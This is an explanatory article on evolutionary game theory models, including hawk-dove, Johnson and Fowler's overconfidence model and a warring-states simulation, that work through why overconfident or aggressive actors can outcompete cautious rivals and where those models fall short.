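# Evolutionary models in which overconfidence and aggression outcompete cautious rivals

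## Overconfidence, aggression and how selection acts on them

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviors spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what others do. Biologists laid most of its foundations in the 1970s to explain how animals fight over food, territory and mates, and social scientists have since applied it to firms, armies and states. In several of its models, actors who overrate their own strength, attack readily or take large gambles can displace rivals who judge accurately and hold back. Whether that result applies to real people, or to the companies and governments now competing to build artificial intelligence, depends on conditions that differ from model to model.

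The result seems odd because a false belief about one's own strength should be harmful. Someone who overestimates his fighting ability will start fights that he loses. Johnson and Fowler (2011), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, note that a large class of economic models assumes such errors away, on the theory that learning or evolution rewards correct beliefs until incorrect ones disappear. Yet overconfidence is common enough that writers have blamed it for the First World War, the Vietnam War and the 2008 financial crisis.

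### How people misjudge themselves

Most of the evidence that people overrate themselves comes from surveys. Van Veelen and Nowak (2011), in *Evolution: Selection for Positive Illusions*, cite a poll of a million high-school students in which 70% called themselves above-average leaders and 2% below average. They also cite a survey in which 94% of professors said they teach better than average, though it covered only the faculty of one university, Nebraska. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, pooled 291 samples with over 950,000 participants and found that people rated themselves above their average peer by 0.78 standard deviations, close to what psychologists conventionally call a large effect. The gap was wider for personality traits than for abilities, so the pooled figure may overstate how much people overrate their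 ability to win a fight.

Psychologists group this tendency with two others under the name "positive illusions". The term goes back to *Illusion and Well-Being* (Taylor and Brown, 1988), which listed unrealistically flattering views of oneself, an exaggerated sense of control (people think they have more influence over dice they throw themselves) and unrealistic optimism about the future. Taylor and Brown argued that these illusions are normal and even help people to be content, care about others and work productively, while moderately depressed people tend to see themselves in a more balanced way.

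Psychologists dispute how far the illusions extend. Colvin and Block challenged the evidence in 1994, and Taylor and Brown replied in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited* (1994) that the critique concentrated on a small part of their article. Part of the problem is that most people can be better than the mean. If a few drivers cause many crashes, most drivers have a better record than the mean and can correctly say so. Surveys that ask for a percentile rank are safer, because a majority cannot be above the median. When the five studies in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017) controlled for statistical artefacts in the usual method of comparing oneself with others, the apparent optimism about future events vanished.

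The word "overconfidence" also covers several different errors, which Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separated:

- **Overestimation** is thinking that one did better than one did. A student believes he answered five quiz questions correctly when he answered three.
- **Overplacement** is wrongly thinking that one did better than others. A student guesses that hers was the best score in the class when half the class beat her.
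- **Overprecision** is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. When researchers ask for a range that is 90% certain to contain, say, the length of the Nile, the ranges people give contain the right answer less than half the time.

Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. Suppose a student expects to score five out of ten on a quiz, but it turns out to be hard and everyone scores two. She senses that it went badly but knows her hunch may be off, so she guesses three. She knows even less about her classmates, so she guesses four for them. She has overestimated her own score but believes she did worse than the class. On easy tasks, people instead underestimate their scores and think they did better than others. Moore and Healy cite an experiment in which participants gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native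 plants of the Amazon, although the true average has to be around 50%.

The outcome of a fight or a race depends on relative strength, so overplacement is the error most relevant to contests. In a contest, overconfidence means believing that one is stronger, or more likely to win, than one really is. The Amazon quiz suggests that people do not hold this belief in every contest, and are least likely to hold it in contests that everyone finds difficult.

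### Different reasons to attack

Overconfidence is only one cause of reckless attacks. Suppose two generals are each deciding whether to storm a fortress, and each has a true 40% chance of success. If victory is worth 10 and defeat is worth −10, the expected payoff of attacking is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2.

The first general thinks his chance of winning is 60%, which would make the attack worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, so he orders it. He is overconfident. The second general knows that her chance is 40%. She attacks because her king will dismiss her unless she wins, and a poor chance of keeping her post is better than none. She is risk-taking, which means accepting a gamble whose odds one knows to be poor or uncertain. The two attacks look identical to the defenders, but an accurate report on the size of the garrison would have stopped only the first general, because the second already knew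 her odds.

A third general might judge the odds correctly but underestimate how much he would lose if defeated. If he believes he would lose 5 when he would really lose 10, he calculates an expected gain of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = +1 and attacks too. He has underrated the chance that a defeat will turn into a rout. This is optimism bias, which means overrating the chance of good outcomes or underrating the chance of bad ones, whatever one's own strength. Zell and colleagues similarly distinguish beliefs about what may happen in the future from beliefs about one's present abilities. Aggression is a willingness to fight whether or not one expects to win, so an aggressive general could storm the fortress at any odds without holding a false belief.

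"Unbiased" and "cautious" are also easy to confuse. An unbiased actor estimates its own strength correctly on average, while a cautious actor stays out of some contests that a bolder actor would enter. The second general is unbiased but far from cautious.

### How a strategy spreads

Evolutionary models track how common each strategy is, where a strategy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A strategy's fitness determines whether it becomes more common. Fitness is the expected number of offspring in biology, and whatever payoff determines survival or imitation in a model of firms or states.

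The simplest way for a trait to spread is by reproduction, when successful individuals leave more offspring who behave as they did. The trait must be heritable and reasonably stable, and for overconfidence the evidence on both is modest. Tymula and Doo (2025), in *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, studied 1,120 twins and estimated that genes account for about 19% of the variation in overestimation and 17% in overplacement. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found mixed evidence that the same people are overconfident from one task to the next. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) disagree, and report a "core overconfidence" that is stable over both short and long periods.

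Genes matter less if people copy others who visibly succeed. A trader who watches a bold colleague get rich may start to trade boldly, and the habit can spread through a bank in months.

Strategies can also spread because their rivals disappear. If an industry has five bold firms and five cautious ones, and three of the cautious firms go bankrupt, the bold share rises from 50% to 71%, even though no firm has changed its behaviour or entered the industry. This process matters for states and large companies, which are few and do not reproduce.

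In all three cases, a strategy's success depends on how well it does relative to the others. In the replicator equation, the standard equation of the field, the share x of the population using a strategy grows at the rate x(f − f̄), where f is the strategy's fitness and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. Whether x grows depends only on the difference between f and f̄, so a strategy that leaves everyone worse off will still spread if its users lose less than their neighbours do.

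Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Reconciling Ecology and Evolutionary Game Theory* that the equation assumes the game is the only source of differences in fitness. This is a weakness because a type that grows faster for reasons outside the game may survive even while losing the game. Similarly, a cautious company with a steady income from another business could outlast bolder competitors that beat it in every direct contest.

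To find where selection ends up, theorists imagine a population in which everyone uses one strategy, add a few individuals with a different one, and check whether the newcomers do better. If no rare alternative can spread, the common strategy is evolutionarily stable. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) brought this idea into wide use. Let E(S, T) be the payoff to strategy S against strategy T. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) is greater than E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) is greater than E(T, T). The second condition covers newcomers who do as well as the majority against the majority, but worse than the majority against other newcomers.

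Stability is always relative to the alternatives included in the model, so a stable strategy may still lose to one the modeller left out.

### The hawk-dove game

Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death. In many snake species, for example, males wrestle without using their fangs. The usual explanation was that restraint is good for the species, but they looked for one based on the advantage to each individual. They simulated contests among five strategies, awarding 60 points for a win and deducting 100 for a serious injury. "Hawk" always fought dangerously until it was injured or its opponent fled, and "Mouse" fled at the first dangerous blow. Two Hawks averaged −19.5 points each, while a Mouse that met a Hawk averaged +19.5, because it escaped unhurt and wasted no time. Mice could therefore invade a population of Hawks.

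Two changes to the model would reverse this result. If each dangerous blow caused serious injury 90% of the time instead of 10%, striking first would be an advantage and Hawk would become stable. The same would happen if retreating unhurt carried the same penalty as an injury.

Later textbooks attribute a simpler game, with two strategies, to this article. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, note that this is, strictly speaking, wrong; the two-strategy version appears in Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. Injury costs C. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning V or losing C, so each can expect (V − C)/2. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets 0. Two doves don't fight,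 and each gets V/2 on average.

With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs to the animal named on the left are:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

Neither strategy can hold the population alone. A lone hawk among doves earns 2 while the doves earn 1 from each other, so hawks spread. A lone dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −1, so doves spread. The population settles where the two do equally well. If p is the share of hawks, that requires

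p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2,

which simplifies to p = V/C. Here that is 2/4, so half the population are hawks. A disturbance corrects itself. If the share of hawks rises to 60%, a hawk averages 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 and a dove averages 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and hawks decline. At 40% the hawks are ahead, 0.8 to 0.6, and they increase.

When the population is half hawks and half doves, every animal averages 0.5, compared with 1 in a population of only doves. Selection leaves the population with half the average payoff it could have had, and no individual can do better by behaving differently.

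If the value of the resource rises to V = 6 while C stays at 4, two hawks expect 1 each, a dove that meets a hawk still gets 0, a hawk that meets a dove gets 6, and two doves get 3 each. Hawk is the better choice against either opponent, so hawks take over completely. Each then earns 1, whereas each would earn 3 if all were doves. The payoffs now have the same ranking as in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which each player gains by defecting but all are worse off when everyone defects. The outcome changes only because the benefit-cost ratio, the value of the prize divided by the cost of fighting for it, has risen from 0.5 to 1.5.

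Some evidence from animals supports these models. Leimar and McNamara conclude that deadly fighting evolves where an animal has little to gain beyond the present contest. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony, and a queen that retreated would survive but gain almost nothing.

The hawk-dove game explains when aggression spreads, but it is an incomplete account of overconfidence because all its animals are equally strong and a hawk attacks without estimating its chances. A false belief about strength can matter only when contestants differ in strength and misjudge one another. Johnson and Fowler built their model by adding those two features.

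## How overrating one's strength wins contested resources

In Johnson and Fowler's model, two actors, such as two bears at a fishing spot, come across something they both want. Each bear decides whether to claim the spot or walk away. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight and the stronger one wins. If neither does, the spot goes unused.

The bears fight because they sometimes misjudge each other's strength. If each could see exactly how strong the other was, the weaker one would leave. A bear that overrates herself gets into more fights and loses some of them, but she also stops giving way to rivals she could have beaten. Whether this helps her overall depends on how valuable the spot is compared with how much a fight would harm her.

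### The rules of the contest

Each actor has a strength, θ. Strengths in the population follow a symmetric curve, such as the normal bell curve. The stronger actor always wins a fight, so the outcome depends on the difference between the two strengths, θ₁ − θ₂. Johnson and Fowler scale strength so that this difference has a variance of 1, so about a third of pairs differ by more than 1.

An actor can misjudge both its rival's strength and its own. The assessment error, ε, is the size of its mistake about its rival. In the simplest version of the model, an actor is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate its rival's strength by exactly ε, so these mistakes average out to zero. The confidence bias, k, is the amount an actor always adds when judging its own strength, so it does not average out. It is positive for an overconfident actor, negative for an underconfident one, and zero for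 an unbiased one.

Actor 1 claims the prize if it thinks it is the stronger of the two:

θ₁ + k₁ > θ₂ + ν₁,

where ν₁ is its mistake about the rival, either +ε or −ε. Adding k to one's own strength has the same effect as subtracting k from the rival's, so the rule also covers an actor who judges itself correctly but underrates everyone else.

The prize is worth r and a fight costs c. An actor gets r − c if it wins a fight, −c if it loses one, r if it claims the prize unopposed, and nothing if it walks away. Its expected fitness is

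E(f) = pW(r − c) + pL(−c) + pO(r),

where pW is the probability of winning a fight, pL of losing one and pO of taking the prize unopposed.

The payoffs differ from those of the usual hawk-dove game in two ways. Both fighters lose c, whereas only the injured loser does in hawk-dove, so two actors who are certain to fight can expect r/2 − c each, which makes fighting less attractive. Backing off is also less attractive, because two of Johnson and Fowler's actors who walk away get nothing, while two doves share the resource.

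### A worked example

Suppose the fishing spot is worth r = 2, a fight costs each bear c = 1, and the assessment error is ε = 1. One bear has strength 0.6 and the other 0.2, and both are unbiased.

The stronger bear sees her rival's strength as either 1.2 or −0.8, and claims the spot only in the second case. The weaker bear sees the stronger bear's strength as either 1.6 or −0.4, and also claims it only in the second case. Four outcomes are equally likely: both bears walk away, the weaker one takes the spot, the stronger one takes it, or they fight and the stronger one wins. The stronger bear gets 0, 0, 2 and 1 respectively, an average of 0.75. The weaker bear averages 0.25.

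If the stronger bear has a bias of k = 1, she sees her own strength as 1.6, which is more than 1.2, so she claims the spot every time. Half the time her rival leaves and she gets 2, and half the time they fight and she gets 1. Her average doubles to 1.5.

If the weaker bear has the bias instead, he sees himself as 1.2, which is still between −0.4 and 1.6, so he claims the spot exactly when he did before. The bias hurts him only against a much stronger rival. If the true gap between them were 1.4 instead of 0.4, an unbiased weaker bear would always leave, but an overconfident one would attack half the time and lose every fight, for an average of −0.5.

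An actor meets all sorts of rivals, so its fitness is an average over every possible gap in strength. If these gaps follow a bell curve, Johnson and Fowler's formulas give the following payoffs to the actor named on the left:

| | Against an unbiased rival | Against an overconfident rival | Against an underconfident rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unbiased (k = 0)** | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| **Overconfident (k = 1)** | 0.85 | 0.52 | 1.12 |
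| **Underconfident (k = −1)** | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

In an unbiased population everyone earns 0.66. An overconfident newcomer earns 0.85, so overconfidence spreads. Once everyone is overconfident they earn only 0.52 each, but nobody can profit by going back. An unbiased newcomer would earn 0.33 and an underconfident one 0.40. (Anyone checking these numbers against the supplement to the paper should use its general formula, because the special case printed for an unbiased newcomer leaves out a term, r/4.)

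### Why the bias pays

In 100 encounters with others of its kind, an unbiased actor takes the prize unopposed about 33 times, wins 9 fights and loses 9. An overconfident newcomer to the same population takes the prize unopposed 41 times, wins 17 fights and loses 15. The newcomer loses more fights, but each loss lowers its payoff by only 1, and the extra prizes more than make up for the losses.

Johnson and Fowler give two reasons why overconfidence can be an advantage. It leads actors to claim prizes that stronger but hesitant rivals don't contest, and it keeps actors from giving up prizes they would have won. In this example, the newcomer's advantage comes entirely from the second effect. Its bias is just large enough to cancel its worst overestimate of a rival, so it never gives way to anyone it could beat. Its additional attacks on stronger rivals all fail, because they happen only when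 the rival is stronger by more than 1, and such a rival never misjudges the gap badly enough to leave.

Half of the newcomer's extra prizes would otherwise have gone unclaimed. It takes the other half from weaker rivals, who would have got them unopposed if it had left. Van Veelen and Nowak emphasize the unclaimed prizes when they explain the model, saying that these are worth an occasional extra fight if fights do little harm.

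*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) compares this to the design of a smoke alarm. An alarm that goes off when someone burns toast is annoying, but a less sensitive one might miss a fire. In a contest, an actor can make the mistake of missing an opportunity or of fighting and losing. An actor who cannot avoid both should lean towards the less harmful mistake, which is losing a fight when the prize is large relative to the harm from fighting.

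### Why everyone ends up poorer

When everyone is unbiased, 17 of every 100 encounters end in a fight, and in another 17 the prize goes unclaimed because both actors leave. When everyone is overconfident, no prize goes unclaimed, but 48 of every 100 encounters end in a fight. The average payoff falls from 0.66 to 0.52.

With only unbiased and overconfident actors, the payoffs rank as in a prisoner's dilemma, with overconfidence as defection. An overconfident newcomer also takes part of its gain directly from its rivals. An unbiased actor earns 0.66 on average against another unbiased actor and half as much against an overconfident one.

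Overconfidence raises a population's average payoff if the prize is valuable enough. With a prize worth r = 5 and a fight costing c = 1, an overconfident population averages 2.02 and an unbiased one 1.90. The unbiased population wastes 17% of the prizes, which at this value is a bigger loss than the overconfident population takes from fighting over nearly half of them. At this level of assessment error, overconfidence gives the higher average once the prize is worth more than about 3.6 times the cost of a fight.

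The changeover occurs only because unclaimed prizes are lost. If two actors who both held back could share the prize, as doves do, overconfidence would add fights without saving any prizes from being lost, and an overconfident population would always do worse than an unbiased one. Sharing would also make overconfidence harder to sustain, because underconfident newcomers could invade an overconfident population whenever r/c was below 2, compared with 1.5 in the original model.

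### Where selection settles

Overconfidence spreads only up to a point. An actor with k = ε already claims every prize it could win, so if everyone else is overconfident too, any further bias only adds fights it will lose. In the example, a hawk, which attacks whatever it sees, would earn 0.26 on entering the overconfident population, half of what the residents earn. Johnson and Fowler treat hawks as actors with infinite positive bias and doves as actors with infinite negative bias, and find that a moderately overconfident actor can invade a population of hawks, of doves, or of any stable mixture of the two.

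How valuable must the prize be for an overconfident population to resist every newcomer? The hardest newcomer to keep out is an underconfident one with k = −ε. Let D be the probability that one particular actor is the stronger of the two, but by less than 2ε. With ε = 1, D is 0.48. Overconfident residents never waste a prize, so each gets half of them on average, and they fight in a share D of encounters. Each resident therefore earns

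r/2 − Dc.

The underconfident newcomer gives up some prizes but avoids most fights, and earns

(1/2 − D/2)r − (D/4)c.

The residents do better if (D/2)r > (3D/4)c, which simplifies to r/c > 3/2. Because D cancels, the threshold is the same however badly actors judge each other, as long as they make some mistakes.

The same calculation for a population of underconfident actors shows that an overconfident newcomer can invade it if r/c is above 1/3. Johnson and Fowler find five equilibria in all:

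| Benefit-cost ratio (r/c) | Always an equilibrium | Sometimes also an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone overconfident (k = ε) | None |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mixture of overconfident (k = ε) and underconfident (k = −ε) actors | Everyone unbiased, if assessment errors are small |
| Below 1/3 | Everyone underconfident (k = −ε) | A mixture of unbiased and very underconfident (k = −2ε) actors, if assessment errors are moderate |

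If the prize in the example drops to r = 1, which is in the middle range, overconfident residents earn only 0.02 each because fighting uses up nearly all their gains. An underconfident newcomer earns 0.14 and invades, but an unbiased one earns about 0.01 and fails.

The actor with an accurate view of itself does worst because it sometimes gives way to a weaker rival and sometimes fights a stronger one. An overconfident actor never makes the first mistake, and an underconfident actor never makes the second.

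Overconfident actors make up (3r − c)/(r + 2c) of the mixed population, which is two-thirds when r = c. Each member of that population then earns 0.18, while an unbiased newcomer would earn 0.11. Members of an entirely unbiased population would earn 0.24 each, but an overconfident newcomer would earn 0.26, so that population could not last.

An unbiased population can sometimes survive when prizes are of intermediate value, but the range that allows this shrinks as assessment errors grow. With ε = 1, r/c must lie between about 0.56 and 0.90. (The supplement gives the upper limit as 2.37 in one place, but that figure results from a dropped term and contradicts the supplement's other formulas.) If ε is above 1.34, so that a typical mistake about a rival is larger than a typical difference in strength, an unbiased population is never stable.

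In this version of the model, when an unbiased population is stable, the mixture of overconfident and underconfident actors is stable too, and which one a population ends up with depends on where it started. Accuracy could persist in a population of accurate actors but would never emerge in one made up of extreme types.

### Mistakes of different sizes

Allowing only two error values makes the mathematics tractable, but real mistakes usually vary in size. Johnson and Fowler ran a second version in which errors follow a bell curve, with small mistakes common and large ones rare. They could not solve this version with formulas, so they simulated it 10,000 times, each time choosing r, c and ε at random between 0 and 5.

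Johnson and Fowler looked for equilibria in two ways. In the first, they paired up 1,000 simulated actors at random, let each survive with a probability that depended on its payoff, and replaced those that died with copies of the survivors. They also gave a few actors in each generation a new, random bias. In the second, they searched for the newcomer that would do best in a population, added it if it beat the residents, and repeated this until no newcomer could invade. The two methods generally agreed. Most of the exceptions, which they checked by hand, came from values close to a threshold or from simulations that had stopped too early.

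The results are simpler than in the two-valued version. Overconfidence takes over if r/c is above roughly 0.7, and underconfidence takes over if it is below. A population of unbiased actors is stable only exactly at the threshold, so almost any change in the value of the prize or the cost of a fight would favor one bias or the other. The mixed populations disappear, which makes sense because a bias can no longer completely eliminate one kind of mistake when errors can be of any size.

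The fall in the threshold from 1.5 to 0.7 means that overconfidence can take over even when a fight costs each side more than the prize is worth. With a prize of 8 and a cost of 10, two actors fighting over the prize would lose 12 between them, but selection would still favor overconfidence. At the same cost to each side, hawks could displace doves completely only if the prize were worth more than 20. An overconfident actor can prosper where a hawk cannot because it still leaves when its rival looks far stronger.

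The conclusion depends heavily on details that are hard to observe. In a contest with r/c = 1, everyone ends up overconfident if errors follow a bell curve, but a third of the population ends up underconfident if errors come in only one size. Nobody has measured the mistakes chief executives or generals make about their rivals well enough to tell which distribution fits better.

### More players, cheaper victories and greater uncertainty

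Johnson and Fowler changed the bell-curve version in two ways to see whether the result would hold.

The first extension of the model adds a third actor. Each actor claims the prize only if it thinks it could beat both of the others. If two or more claim it, each of them loses c, and the winner has to defeat every other claimant in turn. The threshold stayed at about 0.7, but extreme biases required larger assessment errors. The analysis does not cover larger groups.

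They then made fights less damaging for the winner. If a fight takes c from the loser and 0.8c from the winner, overconfidence takes over when r/c is above about 0.6. If it takes only 0.2c from the winner, the threshold is about 0.45. Overconfidence leads to extra wins as well as extra defeats, so anything that reduces the damage to winners makes the bias more advantageous. Many human contests are probably also less damaging for the winner. A company that wins a patent lawsuit may recover some of its legal fees, and an army that wins a battle usually loses fewer soldiers than the one that flees.

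In both versions of the model, greater uncertainty produces a stronger bias. With two-valued errors, k = ε, so if actors misjudge their rivals by twice as much, the bias that wins is also twice as large. Fights also become more common. In an overconfident population, 19 of every 100 encounters end in a fight when ε = 0.25, compared with 48 when ε = 1.

Johnson and Fowler therefore predict that overconfidence will be especially common where people find it hard to judge their rivals, such as in international relations, with new and complex technologies, or with untested leaders and enemies. They conclude that people are likely to become overconfident in "precisely the most dangerous of scenarios".

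That conclusion goes further than the model supports. Uncertainty strengthens whichever bias the ratio of prize to cost, r/c, already favors. If a situation is dangerous because losing would be terrible, c is large and r/c is low, so more uncertainty should make actors more timid. Johnson and Fowler answer that people may have inherited their confidence from a past in which fights did less harm relative to what was at stake. People would then be overconfident today even in contests where caution would do better in the model.

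This may be true, but the model cannot show it, because nobody knows what r/c was for most of human history. Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, call this step speculation and point out that the model produces underconfidence as readily as overconfidence, depending on the ratio. If people were timid, one could explain that just as easily by supposing fights used to be more dangerous. The model would be better supported if someone measured r/c in several kinds of contest and found that confidence rose and fell with it.

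### Overrating the prize

An animal may also fight too readily because it overvalues the prize. This bias can spread in much the same way as overconfidence and optimism bias, but it differs from both because the animal can be right about its own strength and its chances of winning.

In *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions*, Dugatkin and Dugatkin (2011) simulated 2,809 animals competing with their neighbors for food on a grid. Each food item was worth between 0 and 100 units, and an animal was willing to fight for it if it thought the item was worth more than 50. Some animals always judged the food's value accurately, some always overestimated it and some always underestimated it. The other four types overestimated or underestimated it only when hungry, or only when relatively full.

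If one animal was willing to fight and the other was not, the willing one took 75% of the food and the other got nothing. If neither was willing, they split the food equally. If both were willing, they fought, and the winner took 75% while the loser gave up some of the food it had already eaten. The chance of winning depended on the two animals' fighting scores, which rose after a victory and fell after a defeat. Types that collected more food made up more of the next generation.

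Suppose a food item is worth 40 units. Two accurate animals both decline to fight and get 20 each. An animal that overestimates food by 50% thinks the item is worth 60, so it is willing to fight and takes 30 units, while its accurate neighbor gets nothing. But when two overestimators meet, they fight. The winner gets 30 and the loser takes a net loss, so they average at most 15 each. As in Johnson and Fowler's example, the bias helps the animal that has it but leaves a population of such animals worse off, at least for food of this value.

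Dugatkin and Dugatkin ran the simulation 360 times with all seven types starting out about equally common. Animals that always overestimated food took over the whole population in 269 runs, and animals that overestimated it when hungry took over in the other 91, so the accurate type never won.

They then tested whether the winning type, the overestimators, could invade from a small minority. For each of their 36 combinations of settings, they started with 1% overestimators and 99% accurate animals and ran the simulation ten times. In every combination, the overestimators took over in at least three of the ten runs and died out in the rest. If the two types had been equally good, the minority would have taken over by luck in about one run in a hundred.

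These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the simulation's rules favor fighting. A fight destroys only a quarter of the food, the loser always survives, and an animal that backs down gets nothing. Dugatkin and Dugatkin accept that overestimating food may win only because it makes animals fight more often. They also did not vary the rule that an animal fights for anything it values at more than 50 units. An accurate animal willing to fight for anything above 33 would have behaved the same as one that overestimated food by 50%.

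They knew of no study that had measured whether real animals overestimate food. Real contestants sometimes value the same thing differently, and *Subjective and objective components of resource value additively increase aggression* reports that this affects how hard parasitoid insects fight. But a difference in value need not be a mistake, since a starving animal is probably right to value a meal more than a well-fed one does.

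### What the model leaves out

In Johnson and Fowler's model, a rival sees an actor's true strength plus or minus an error, and the actor's confidence has no effect on what the rival sees. Johnson and Fowler designed the model this way to show that overconfidence can be advantageous without bluffing. Most real contestants, however, try to impress or size up their opponents before they fight. Red deer, for example, roar and walk side by side, as *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* describes.

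Adding signals can change the result considerably. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016), in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, kept the same payoffs but let actors exaggerate their strength to others as well as to themselves. Bluffing and overconfidence both rose to high levels when bluffing went unpunished, but overconfidence almost died out, whatever the value of r/c, when fights were frequent and always exposed bluffers. This is partly because exposure immediately cut a bluffer's overconfidence to the lowest level in the population, whereas real people caught exaggerating do not always become modest.

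The actors also cannot learn, so an actor's bias stays the same however many fights it loses. The population changes only because some types survive or find imitators. Actors also do not make full use of what they see. Suppose that ε = 1 and an actor perceives a rival's strength as 2. The rival's true strength must be either 1 or 3. If strengths follow a bell curve, a strength of 1 is about 3,000 times more common than a strength of 3. The actor could therefore be almost certain that it had overestimated its rival, but it still acts as if the rival's strength were 2.

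Castellano (2014) notes in *Bayes' rule and bias roles in the evolution of decision making* that Johnson and Fowler assume the actors' decision rule and information instead of letting these evolve. This leaves their model open to the objection, made by Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, that selection may favor biased behavior without favoring a false belief.

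The loser of a contest in the model incurs c and can go on to the next one. Johnson and Fowler say that r and c can stand for averages, so c could include a small chance of death. But a single number cannot capture a series of contests that ends with one defeat, because an actor that enters more fights is then less likely to survive to the later ones. The simulations also replace every actor that dies, which keeps the population at 1,000, so recklessness cannot wipe it out.

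Finally, a fight in the model harms only those who take part in it, whereas a real price war may bankrupt the companies' suppliers and a real war between two states may ruin a neighbor. Adding such harm to the model would not necessarily slow the spread of overconfidence. Suppose that fighting in the first example also lowered every actor's payoff by 0.4, whether it fought or not. The unbiased residents would earn 0.26 instead of 0.66, and the overconfident newcomer 0.45 instead of 0.85. The newcomer would still be ahead by 0.19, so its bias would spread just as before.

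## How frequent attacks and large gambles produce the survivors

In Johnson and Fowler's model, actors meet in pairs, and the loser of a fight can go on to the next one. Real states have several neighbors, and a state that loses too many wars disappears. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, built a simulation with both features to see whether overconfident states would destroy themselves. Many did, but the states that conquered everyone else were usually overconfident too.

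### A simulated world of warring states

The simulation is an agent-based model, in which each actor follows fixed rules and a computer tracks it separately. The world is a 30-by-30 grid of provinces, divided at the start among 50 states, which hold an average of 18 provinces each. Every state begins with 10 units of resources per province and collects one more from each province every round.

Each state also has a confidence factor, α, and estimates its own resources at α times their true size. It estimates its rivals' resources correctly. A state with α = 1 is unbiased, and a state with α = 2 overestimates its own resources by a factor of two. The starting values of α are random, with half above 1 and half below. About one state in twelve starts above 4.

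In each round, a state estimates its chance of defeating each of its neighbors and picks the one it is most likely to beat. It attacks if that chance is above the attack threshold, w, which is 0.5 in the main simulations. Since equally strong states have even odds, a state attacks its weakest neighbor whenever it believes it is stronger than that neighbor.

The confidence factor affects only this decision. The chance of winning depends on the resources each side actually commits, and the winner takes one border province, chosen at random, from the loser. If a state loses its capital, its remaining provinces become independent states with the same α, so that level of confidence can persist for a while after the original state is conquered.

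Suppose a state has 180 units of resources and its weakest neighbor has 240. The state stays at peace if it is unbiased, but if its α is 1.5, it thinks it has 270 units and attacks, although it has only 43% of the two states' combined resources and will probably lose.

An unbiased state already attacks when it is stronger than its weakest neighbor, so the only wars overconfidence can add are attacks on stronger neighbors. One would expect overconfident states to die out because they start these extra wars against stronger opponents.

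Johnson and colleagues ran the simulation 200 times, stopping each run when only one state was left or when 50 rounds had passed without a war. Most runs ended with a single state. The typical survivor was overconfident, and in one run they show in detail, confidence settled at an α of around 4.

They then varied the size of the grid, whether it had edges, the number of states, how reliably the stronger side won and how widely confidence varied at the start. They ran each of the 162 resulting combinations 50 times. The median final α was above 1 in every combination. If confidence had made no difference to survival, the median would have fallen below 1 in about half.

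The median survivor was always overconfident, but the size of the bias varied widely. The medians ranged from 1.05, an overestimate of only 5%, to 3.09, and averaged 1.61. States with extremely high or low confidence did badly.

### More wars, more chances to grow

Johnson and colleagues call their first explanation the "lottery effect". Overconfident states fight more wars, which is like buying more lottery tickets. Many of these states lose too often and disappear, but a few win several wars in a row and grow quickly.

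Suppose that a state gains one province for each war it wins and loses one for each war it loses. A bold state fights ten wars with a 45% chance of winning each, while a careful state fights two with a 60% chance. On average, the bold state loses one province and the careful state gains 0.4. But the careful state can never gain more than two provinces, while the bold state has a 10% chance of gaining four or more. If the world contains many states of both kinds, the largest will all be bold.

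Early luck also makes later success more likely, because each conquered province adds to the winner's income and reduces the loser's. Johnson and colleagues compare this to the colonization of Africa and India, where powers that gained an early foothold could use it to expand further.

Careful states are also less safe than they look, because they can be attacked even when they choose not to start wars. Unbiased and underconfident states fight a larger share of their wars as the victims of stronger neighbors, and these wars gradually wear them down.

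### Several attackers, one victim

The second explanation depends on states having more than one neighbor. A state attacked from two sides must divide its resources, which makes each attacker more likely to win.

In the earlier example, a state with 180 units attacked one with 240 and had 43% of the combined resources. Suppose a second state, also with 180 units and the same amount of territory, attacks the same victim in the same round. The victim can send only 120 units to each front. Each attacker now has 60% of the resources on its front and will probably win, even though each was wrong to think it was stronger than the victim.

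These attackers choose the same target because it is the weakest state in the area, not because they have agreed to cooperate. Overconfident states join in more often because they attack more often. States cannot foresee these joint attacks, so an unbiased state knows its own strength but underestimates its chances against a neighbor that another state is about to attack. Overconfident states may succeed partly because their bias happens to offset this error.

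### Wars that careful states should have fought

The third explanation is the attack threshold. If w is above 0.5, states require better than even odds before they attack, so unbiased states turn down wars they would probably win.

If the threshold is set so that a state attacks only when it thinks it has twice its neighbor's resources, an unbiased state with 180 units will leave a neighbor with 100 units alone. A state with α = 2 thinks it has 360 units and attacks. Its bias cancels out the strict threshold, so it attacks exactly when it is the stronger side.

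This explanation cannot account for the main result. The simulations behind that result used a threshold of 0.5, at which an unbiased state always attacks a weaker neighbor unless it has a better target, so only the underconfident states were too timid. The lottery effect and the simultaneous attacks must therefore explain why overconfident states also outlasted unbiased ones.

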